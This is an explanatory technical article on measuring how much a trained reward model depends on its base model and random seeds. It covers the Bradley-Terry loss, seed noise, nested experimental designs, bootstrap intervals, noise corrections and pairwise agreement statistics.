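# Measuring how much a trained reward model depends on its initialisation

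## Reward models and what their starting point consists of

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to grade text. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Companies that build chatbots need reward models because people cannot judge every response a chatbot produces during training. The companies collect perhaps a hundred thousand human judgements of the form "response A is better than response B", train a reward model on them to give higher scores to the kind of response people prefer, and use its scores from then on.

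Developers train a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, because grading answers takes a command of language that a hundred thousand comparisons are far too few to teach. The base model may be a raw pretrained network or one that its developer has already tuned to follow instructions. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still disagree, either because they started from different base models or because some random choice in training differed. These causes are hard to tell apart, partly because "where training started" can refer to several things.

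### From next-word prediction to a single score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each one, called the hidden state. Its output layer turns the last hidden state into one number for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and these numbers give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this output layer with one that produces a single number. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post that analyses one such model, describes replacing a d_model × vocab_size layer with a d_model × 1 layer, where d_model is the length of the hidden state.

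*CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, follows a typical current recipe. It computes the score as

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b,$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, h_last the hidden state at the final token, w a vector of weights and b one extra number. The new layer starts out random. Training then adjusts it together with all the weights of the base model, in this case two versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

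Nearly all of the starting weights come from the base model. The model in the forum post has about seven billion parameters and a hidden state of about 4,000 entries, so the new score layer adds only about 4,000 random weights to the billions that pretraining has already set. Even so, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that training through a random score layer can distort the features the base model learned in pretraining, which makes the reward model worse on text unlike its training data.

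### The loss and the constant it leaves free

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one the human judge preferred. To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Suppose every item i has a positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Now write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the probability becomes

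$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model gives the first response an 82% chance of being the preferred one. The loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

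In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the first response and 1.70 if the judge chose the second. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons by widening the gap where the model ranks a pair correctly and narrowing or reversing it where the model ranks a pair incorrectly.

Only the gap appears in the formula. Take a trained reward model and add some number C(x) to every score it gives for prompt x, with a different number for each prompt if you like. Then

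$$\big(r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss. The preference data cannot favour one choice of C(x) over another. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 express exactly the same preference as scores of 102.0 and 100.5.

The number b in the score layer cancels in every comparison, so its gradient is zero and, without weight decay, it keeps its initial value throughout training. Two models can therefore differ in b solely because of their initialisation. No amount of preference data would remove this difference, but it doesn't affect which response either model ranks higher. A measure of dependence on initialisation has to ignore such differences.

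Raw scores are not. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained reward models for summarisation with four random seeds each. For their models with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on validation pairs hardly moved from seed to seed: 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average score was 0.925 with a standard deviation of 2.386. That second figure is larger than the typical spread of scores inside a single one of these models, about 1.4. Anyone who compared raw scores would conclude that the four models had little in common, while their accuracy was almost identical. (Equal accuracy does not show that they ranked the same pairs correctly, which is a separate matter.)

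The free constant also causes practical problems. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking, for instance, the median or lowest of their scores for a response. If each model has its own C(x), the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest constant. They therefore added a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores for each prompt towards zero on average. Hugging Face's widely used training library offers the same penalty as an option, off by default (*TRL documentation*). Huang and colleagues used a cruder fix from earlier work at OpenAI. After training, they shifted all scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which removes one overall constant but leaves the separate constant for each prompt. Others,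 such as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), avoid the problem by reporting only score differences.

Unlike adding a constant, multiplying the scores changes the loss, so the data do constrain the scale. Doubling all the scores, for example, turns the 82% in the example above into 95%. Two models can still end up on different scales because one has trained for longer or fits its data more closely. A gap of 1.5 in one model therefore need not correspond to a gap of 1.5 in the other, even after correcting for the constants.

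### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model, called the policy in this setting, produces n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but it requires generating n responses instead of one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Since a policy trained for score alone tends to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with:

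$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the price of moving.

C(x) does not affect the ideal result of either procedure. It raises the scores of all n candidates equally, so the same one wins, and in RLHF it adds an amount that the policy cannot influence. The exception is an implementation choice by Huang and colleagues, who give a fixed score of −1 to any response that lacks an end marker. How harsh that penalty is depends on the other scores, which C(x) shifts.

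### What changes with the seed, and what changes with the base model

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Retraining a reward model "with a different seed" normally means changing the fine-tuning seed, which controls the randomness in reward model training but not in any earlier stage. The fine-tuning seed has two main effects.

A reward model's starting point depends first on the random weights of the score layer. Huang and colleagues draw these from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(d_model + 1), or about 0.016 for a hidden state of 4,000 entries. Each seed gives different weights, so the untrained model already ranks responses along a different direction.

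The seed also affects the order of the preference data. Training processes the comparisons in small batches, and each batch changes the weights used for the next. The order is not strictly part of the starting point, since two runs with identical initial weights can diverge at the first batch. But the effects of initial weights and data order are hard to separate in practice, because one seed commonly sets both. According to the Hugging Face documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*, data sampling uses the same seed as the model unless the user supplies a separate one. To find out which of the two matters, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

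Starting weights can also differ even when the seed is fixed. In another thread, *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer*, a user had set the seed but got slightly different results from two runs, because the program had created the model, including its random output layer, before the seed took effect. So a statement that the seed was fixed is not quite enough to show that the score layers started with the same weights.

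The pretraining seed is set earlier, in the run that produced the base model. Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models for each task and model size to study its influence. In their work, the seed controlled both the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from the corpus. Two pretraining runs that differ only in this seed use the same architecture and corpus but produce different base models. Few researchers can afford to vary it. Most use base models that companies have released, with only one pretraining run available for each.

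Choosing a different released base model changes much more. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, varying the base model's family, size and stage of instruction tuning, along with the preference data and training settings. Family, size and tuning stage all affected scores on their benchmark. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat much larger Llama-based ones at judging mathematics, and larger base models gave better reward models overall. A reward model built on Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.8 out of 100, while the best ones built on three successive stages of Tulu 3, another organisation's tuning of the same pretrained network, scored between 68.2 and 68.7. All four share a single pretraining run, so the gap cannot come from the pretraining corpus or seed. Some of it might be luck, since these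 comparisons use the best run for each base model across several training settings and seeds.

| What may differ between two reward models | New fine-tuning seed | New pretraining seed | Another released base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights of the score layer | Yes | Not if the fine-tuning seed stays fixed | Often, even with the seed fixed |
| Order of the preference data | Usually | Not if the fine-tuning seed stays fixed | Not if the fine-tuning seed stays fixed |
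| Pretrained weights | No | Yes | Yes, unless only the tuning stage differs |
| Pretraining corpus | No | Same corpus, different sample | Usually, across families |
| Architecture and size | No | No | Often |
| Instruction tuning | No | No | Often |

The right-hand column shows why a comparison between model families is hard to interpret. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found value differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained with the same preference data, training settings and random seeds. These are careful controls, but the same seed cannot give two score layers the same initial weights if the base models' hidden states differ in length, because the layers then have different numbers of weights. Changing the family also changes the pretraining seed, along with the data and design. Without a second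 Llama pretrained from scratch on the same corpus, nobody can tell how much of a difference comes from Llama's data and design and how much from the randomness of one pretraining run.

A same-base pair is two reward models trained from one base model with different fine-tuning seeds. A cross-base pair is two reward models trained on the same preference data from different base models, whether these differ in family, size, tuning or only pretraining seed. Some published experiments do not fit neatly into either category. Huang and colleagues also used their four seeds in an earlier stage, when they tuned the language model on human-written summaries before turning it into a reward model. Their four reward models therefore started from slightly different base models, and the reported variation includes more than the effect of the fine-tuning seed.

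Practitioners generally know that random choices matter. Lambert advises running several seeds on the best few settings, because the seed can have a real effect on the final model and a team can keep whichever run turns out best. This is sensible for a developer who wants one good model, but it leaves outsiders with only one trained model from each base model and no record of how much the discarded runs varied.

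Suppose two reward models are trained on the same 100,000 comparisons, one starting from a Llama model and the other from a Gemma model, and they disagree about which of two responses is better on a good share of new prompts. A second run from the same Llama model, with only the fine-tuning seed changed, would also disagree with the first on some prompts. How much of the disagreement between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models comes from their starting models, and how much of that would remain if both had trained on a million comparisons?

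## Telling a persistent effect from noise

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the starting models, an experimenter has to retrain from each of them with new fine-tuning seeds and see which differences recur. Finding out how much disagreement would remain with a million comparisons requires a separate experiment with more data.

A difference between base models is reproducible if it reappears under new fine-tuning seeds, and durable if it does not shrink to zero as the preference data grow. An effect of initialisation is persistent only if it is both reproducible and durable.

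A difference that appears with every seed can still disappear with more training data. Suppose that Llama-based reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons favour shorter answers than Gemma-based ones, whatever the seed, and that the comparisons contain good evidence about how long people like answers to be. The difference comes from the base models, and 1,000 comparisons are too few to remove it. With a million, both groups would learn the same length preference.

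A difference between two reward models can persist however much preference data they are trained on and still depend on the random seed. The number b in the score layer is a trivial example, because preference data never change it and a new seed can reverse the difference between two models' values of b. A less trivial case would be preference data with no Welsh in them. More of the same data would never settle how to rank two Welsh answers, so two reward models could disagree about them indefinitely. If the random score layer determines the ranking, each new seed gives a different disagreement, and none of them is evidence about Llama or Gemma.

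### Where the noise comes from

The fine-tuning seed can matter a great deal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve their accuracy with better training corpora. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any of the differences between corpora and recipes they had been interpreting. They calculated that, with this much noise, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to reliably detect a real difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, especially when one is far from the other two. Huang and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, differed by only a few tenths of a point in accuracy,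 so an experimenter has to measure the seed noise in each new setting.

According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), none of the recent papers claiming that reinforcement learning changes a model's internals compares the change with the variation between repeated training runs. In one case it cites, 146 internal features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

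Fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness. To save time, the software that runs neural networks on graphics processors may do the same calculation in a slightly different order on each run, which changes the rounding. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested this and found that it changed the output of one operation by 0.003%. Switching this behaviour off reduces speed by about 15%.

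To measure how much each source of randomness contributes, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers per source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Two networks with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images on average. The figure was 10.6% when only the data order varied and 10.5% when only hardware nondeterminism did. They then changed a single weight before training by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows, and disagreement was again 10.6%. In these networks, any disturbance, however small, grows to about the same size by the end of training, so it is pointless to ask whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. In linear models, the same tiny change did not alter any predictions.

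A reward model starts from a pretrained network, though, and pretrained networks are less sensitive to small disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, disturbed one slightly and trained both with exactly the same randomness. They then measured the "barrier" between the trained copies, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. For image networks trained from scratch, disturbing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier, while the same disturbance 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Pretrained networks withstood disturbances orders of magnitude larger.

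More pretraining did not always improve stability, however. With BERT, an older language model, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was the least stable in fine-tuning on two of five tasks, and longer pretraining also reduced stability in the newer OLMo. A barrier is only a rough guide to whether two reward models will rank responses alike, since networks with no barrier between them can still differ on individual examples. But if stability varies with the base model, the seed noise measured in Llama-based reward models may differ from that in Gemma-based ones.

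The preference data are another source of noise. Training on a fresh set of 100,000 comparisons would produce somewhat different reward models. Same-base and cross-base pairs both hold the data fixed, so comparing them leaves this variation out, and the result strictly applies only to that dataset. Some labels are also wrong, or another judge would have reversed them. Every model in the experiment trains on the same bad labels, and to the extent that the models learn them, they agree with each other more. Bad labels in the test data reduce measured accuracy but don't affect how often two models agree, because that calculation doesn't use the labels.

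Lastly, runs can differ in score because the test set is finite. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but it was hardly a better classifier. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points above average on the other half. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.15 points on the actual test set, but Jordan estimates that it would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

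For problems with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simple approximation for the variance in test accuracy between runs:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n},$$

where n is the number of test examples. A reward model that gets 30% of 2,000 test pairs wrong would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from this source alone. The formula assumes that when 70% of runs prefer the first response, that response is the correct choice 70% of the time. This is doubtful for human preferences, where every run may agree on a pair and the recorded label may still go the other way. In that case the real variation is smaller than the formula predicts.

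Total accuracy varies little between runs because each run gets different borderline cases right, and the gains and losses nearly cancel. In Jordan's tests, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. 21.8% got both right, almost exactly the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore disagree on many pairs, and detecting this requires comparing their results on individual items.

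Jordan found two exceptions relevant to reward models. Runs that fine-tuned the larger version of BERT really differed in quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points. Differences between runs also grew when the test images were unlike the training images, from 0.034 points on ordinary photographs to 0.257 on sketches. Reward models are often in the second situation, because they score text from a policy, and that text may be quite different from the responses in the preference data.

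### Several base models, several runs from each

A nested experiment can separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the fine-tuning seed. The experimenter trains several reward models from each of several base models, using different fine-tuning seeds but the same preference data, and has every reward model score the same test items. Eisenstein and colleagues used such a design, with five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. For example, four base models with five runs each give 20 reward models, which form 40 pairs with the same base model and 150 pairs with different base models.

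Let an item be a prompt with two responses, and let its score be the first response's score minus the second's. This removes the free constant C(x). Next, standardise each model's scores by subtracting their mean over all items and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes differences in scale. The standardised score that run s from base model b gives to item i is then a sum of three parts:

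$$z_{bsi} = g_i + u_{bi} + e_{bsi}.$$

The shared signal g is the same in every model. The base-by-item part u is what all runs from base model b have in common on an item beyond g. The seed-by-item part e is the remainder, which is specific to a single run.

Call the variances of these parts across items G, U and E. If the parts are uncorrelated, G + U + E = 1, because the scores are standardised. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. Two runs from the same base model have g and u in common, while two runs from different base models have only g. All other products average to zero, which leaves

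$$r_{\text{same}} = G + U, \qquad r_{\text{cross}} = G, \qquad r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{cross}} = U.$$

The between-base gap is the mean similarity of same-base pairs minus the mean similarity of cross-base pairs. When similarity is measured by correlation, this gap equals the base-by-item variance. The noise floor is how much models differ when only the fine-tuning seed changes, which here is 1 − r_same, or E.

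Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Shared part | Base part | Seed part | Same-base correlation | Cross-base correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

Suppose a researcher trains one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma, first on a small dataset (case A) and then on a larger one (case B). The cross-base correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.78 only because the seed noise has fallen. The base part is unchanged, though the researcher could easily conclude from the correlation that more data had reduced the base model's influence. In case C the correlation is also 0.78, but the base part is only a third as large. The researcher cannot distinguish case B from case C by the cross-base correlation alone, and needs at least a second run from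 each base model.

The calculation treats the base parts of different base models as unrelated. This is implausible for related models, such as two instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama network, which will share much of their base part. If the set includes related models, it is better to report the correlation for each pair of base models than one average over all pairs. Similarly, if runs vary more for some base models than for others, it is better to report the noise separately for each base model.

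A gap above zero is evidence of a reproducible effect at one data size. To test whether the effect persists with more data, the experimenter can repeat the whole grid at larger data sizes and fit a curve to the gaps.

### How much evidence twenty models contain

The 150 cross-base pairs in the example above are not independent, because each reward model belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs. A single bad run, like the one that scored 68.7 in Greek, pulls down all 19. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will be much too small.

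Extra runs don't fully solve this, because they provide information about the base models already in the experiment and none about others. Suppose some measure of bias varies between base models with a variance of 0.18, and between runs from one base model with a variance of 0.12. With B base models and S runs from each, the average has a variance of

$$\frac{0.18}{B} + \frac{0.12}{BS}.$$

Ten runs from each of two base models give a variance of 0.096. Two runs from each of ten base models also require training 20 reward models, but reduce the variance to 0.024. With only two base models, even an unlimited number of runs could not bring the variance below 0.09.

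Two checkpoints are enough to test the narrower claim that those particular checkpoints lead to different reward models. The experimenter can compare the gap between the two groups of reward models with the gap under every other way of grouping them. Ten reward models, five from each checkpoint, can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the checkpoint made no difference, the true grouping would have a 1 in 126 chance of giving the largest gap. With only two runs from each checkpoint, there are three possible groupings, so the true one would give the largest gap one time in three by chance, which is too often for any result to be convincing.

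Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a method for broader claims. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds, so that researchers could check whether a finding about BERT held for more than one copy of it. Their "multi-bootstrap" estimates the uncertainty of such a finding. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new sample from the data with replacement, so that some observations appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the spread of the results indicates how much the original one might owe to chance. The multi-bootstrap does this for models and test items at once. Applied to a bias measure on reward models, it would go like this:

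1. From the B base models, draw B with replacement.
2. From the n test items, draw n with replacement, and use these items for every model.
3. For each base model drawn, calculate the measure on these items and average it over all of that base model's fine-tuning seeds.
4. Average over the base models drawn and record the result.
5. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded values form an approximate confidence interval.

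Step 3 averages over the fine-tuning seeds because several runs from one base model are not separate evidence about base models in general. When comparing two treatments of the same base models, such as training on two preference datasets, we use the same draw of base models for both in each repetition. If the two groups have different base models, each group gets its own draw, but both use the same items. The p-value for the claim that a difference is positive is the fraction of repetitions in which the difference is negative.

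Sellam and colleagues tried this on gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They compared two ways of using text with swapped pronouns to reduce the bias: a short extra round of training and pretraining from scratch. The bias score was 0.256 after the short round and 0.192 after full pretraining. Resampling both the pretraining seeds and the 60 occupations in the test gave a p-value of 0.132, which is weak evidence of a difference. Resampling only the seeds, which treats those 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, gave 0.005, and the result would have looked clear. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053.

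The method has limits with reward models. Sellam and colleagues prove that it works for measures that average a score over examples, provided there are many seeds and many test examples. With three base models, only ten different collections are possible, and one draw in nine consists of the same base model three times. The between-base gap is also a problem because it is calculated from pairs. If a draw contains Llama twice, the program has to leave out the pair made up of the two copies, which would otherwise count as a cross-base comparison.

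### Correcting for scores that change with the seed

The psychologist Charles Spearman had a similar problem in 1904. Two tests that each contain random error will correlate less strongly than the abilities they measure. Error inflates the variance of each test, but if the errors are independent, they leave the covariance between the tests alone. Spearman's correction undoes the damage by dividing by the tests' reliabilities:

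$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}}.$$

The reliability ρ of a test is the share of its variance that is not error. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a paper on proteins in yeast, estimates it by measuring everything twice and correlating the two sets of results. For reward models, a second measurement is a second run from the same base model, so the correlation between same-base runs estimates reliability. To correct for seed noise, we divide the cross-base correlation by the geometric mean of the two same-base correlations. In case A this gives 0.70 / 0.88, or about 0.80, which is the correlation we would expect between Llama-based and Gemma-based models if each were averaged over infinitely many seeds. A value of 1 would mean that seed noise accounts for all the disagreement.

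The corrected correlation and the between-base gap both remove the noise, but one can change while the other does not. If the raw seed noise in case A falls from 0.12 to 0.04 while the other raw parts stay at 0.70 and 0.18, the total variance falls to 0.92. The standardised base part then rises from 0.18 to 0.18 / 0.92, or 0.20. The gap has grown slightly because it is a share of the total variance, although the base models have not changed. The corrected correlation stays at 0.80, so both measures are worth reporting.

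A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so it may not be obvious what counts as measurement error. Researchers who compare neural networks with people disagree on whether a trained network has any. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) treats a vision model as free of measurement noise and corrects only for the unreliability of the brain recordings, which raises one correlation from 0.390 to 0.456. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), the researchers instead trained each architecture ten times with different seeds and used the average correlation between runs as the model's reliability.

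*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) defines reliability as the share of the differences between items that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Whether to correct for it depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how its finished reward model differs from a competitor's doesn't need the correction, because it will deploy that model and the scores are exact. A researcher who wants to know how starting from Llama affects a reward model should apply it, because the finished model is only one of many that Llama could have led to.

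The correction depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be. When Li and Ni calculated two difficulty scores for images from the same training run, the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.28. Errors could also be correlated when a Llama-based and a Gemma-based run share a fine-tuning seed, because both runs then process the comparisons in the same order. Any errors that this order produces in both models would raise the cross-base correlation and make the base models look more alike than they are. Matching the seeds, as Christian and colleagues did, is a sensible control when comparing two individual models, but using different seeds is safer when calculating the corrected correlation.

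The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni got impossible values (above 1 in magnitude) in 70 of 100 image classes, the largest about 24,000. They prove that the expected squared error is infinite even when the reliabilities come from separate seeds. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval, which keeps the result within bounds.

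The reliabilities are estimates, so a confidence interval should account for their uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives an example with 100 people in each sample, reliabilities of 0.5 and an observed correlation of 0.6. The usual interval, which treats the reliabilities as known, runs from 0.95 to 1, while Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1. This uncertainty matters less for reward models with same-base correlations near 0.9 and thousands of test items. But a reliability estimated from two runs can still be badly wrong if one of the runs was unusual, and adding test items won't fix that error.

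Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, gives a real example, although its models solve mathematics problems and are not reward models. Duan collected 18 post-training runs, eight from one base model and ten from another, and measured how much each run improved on individual problems. The average improvements from the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25. Hardly any of this disagreement is noise, because each average was very reliable. Duan's "noise ceilings", which are the square roots of the reliabilities, were 0.90 and 0.91 on the same problems. Dividing 0.25 by both to correct for noise raises the correlation only to about 0.31.

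This is good evidence of a reproducible effect, especially because the runs came mostly from different research groups and used different algorithms. But the comparison covers only two base models. One could write up to 31,744 tokens per answer and the other only 3,072, which may explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether the difference would persist with more training data.

### When a pretraining seed counts as noise

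Fine-tuning seeds are noise in any claim about a base model, but pretraining seeds are harder to classify. Under Li and Ni's rule for such cases, a setting is part of what the researcher is measuring if the reported result names it, as in "accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt". A setting is noise to average over if the result does not name it and any other setting would have done as well.

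Whether differences between pretraining runs count as signal or noise depends on the claim being tested. The claim that reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B rank these words higher is about one checkpoint, so anything peculiar to the pretraining run that produced it is part of the signal. A broader claim is that Meta's architecture and training data lead to reward models that rank these words higher. This covers a family of models, most of which nobody has trained. The choice of pretraining seed is arbitrary for this claim, so whatever changes with the seed is noise.

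Suppose the base part of 0.18 in case A consists of 0.12 from the family and 0.06 from the pretraining seed. Two runs from the same checkpoint then have a correlation of 0.88, two runs from different pretrainings of the same family have 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82, and two runs from different families have 0.70. With the same reward models and scores, the effect is 0.18 and the noise 0.12 for a claim about the checkpoint, but the effect is 0.12 and the noise 0.18 for a claim about the family, because the 0.06 from the pretraining seed then counts as noise.

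The MultiBERTs allow the effect of the pretraining seed to be measured, again on tasks other than scoring responses. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint several times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two runs from the same checkpoint agreed on 93.6% of test examples, and two runs from different checkpoints agreed on 90.1%. On examples designed to defeat common shortcuts, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. The gap almost doubled on this unfamiliar material, and it came entirely from the pretraining seed, since the architecture and corpus were the same. In the pronoun task, the standard deviation of average bias scores across the 25 checkpoints was 0.11, compared with about 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

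With one Llama checkpoint and one Gemma checkpoint, an experimenter can estimate only the total of 0.18. Adding fine-tuning seeds or preference data will not separate that total into its components. Li and Ni advise experimenters who are in doubt to treat a setting as part of the claim and report each setting separately. Here, that means naming the checkpoints and making no claim about the model families.

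## Agreement on held-out preference pairs

Pairwise agreement is the share of held-out pairs (pairs that neither model trained on) for which two reward models give the higher score to the same response. Neither the free constant C(x) nor the scale of the scores affects which response scores higher, so agreement avoids both problems with raw scores.

Accuracy is how often one model picks the response that the human judge picked. Calculating it requires human labels, while calculating agreement does not.

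### How accuracy limits agreement

There are only two responses to choose from, so two models that are both wrong about a pair have made the same choice. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Suppose that both have accuracy a, which is at least one half, and that both are wrong on a share w of the pairs. Each is then wrong alone on a share 1 − a − w, and

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2(1 - a - w).$$

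If the two models never make the same mistake, w is zero and agreement is 2a − 1, its lowest possible value. If they make all the same mistakes, agreement is 1. If their errors are independent, w is (1 − a)² and agreement is a² + (1 − a)².

| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

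Two very accurate models will therefore agree on most pairs even if they have nothing in common except being right.

### Correcting for shared right answers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same images. They took Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare two raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong. The result, which they call error consistency, is

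$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}},$$

where the expected agreement of two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Independent errors give a value of 0 and identical errors give 1.

Suppose two reward models trained on a small dataset each have an accuracy of 0.70 and agree on 0.80 of the test pairs. Their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.52. With more training data, their accuracy rises to 0.80 and their agreement to 0.85, so their error consistency is (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.53. Agreement has risen by five points because both models are right more often. Error consistency, the excess of shared errors over chance relative to the largest excess possible, has hardly changed.

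*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa for two equally accurate models as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, if it answered the rest independently. In the first example, copying 52% of the answers and agreeing by chance on 58% of the rest gives a total agreement of 80%.

Human preference labels complicate this interpretation because many are doubtful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Two reward models that each identify the better response 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of pairs. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracy of both models is 70%, and their error consistency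 is (0.82 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.57. That is higher than in either example above, although the two models share no more real mistakes than expected by chance. High error consistency is therefore poor evidence that two models have a common origin. Comparing same-base model pairs with cross-base model pairs is safer, because both are tested against the same bad labels.

### Base models with different accuracies

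Another problem with kappa is that it cannot reach 1 when the two models' accuracies differ. If one model is right on 80% of pairs and the other on 70%, they must disagree on at least 10%. Their expected agreement is 0.62, so their error consistency cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. Two runs from the same base model usually have similar accuracies, so their maximum is close to 1.

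Reward models trained from different base models differ in accuracy, often by a lot. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, turned 40 chat models into reward models using the same preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%.

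They also compared reward models trained from different versions of one pretrained network, Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model trained from the raw network scored 72.9, and the one from Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2. Those from the three successive stages of Tulu 3 scored 84.2, 81.6 and 80.2. Malik and colleagues, using other data and a newer benchmark, found Meta's version ahead of all three Tulu stages, so the order of the models with closer scores may depend on the test or on chance.

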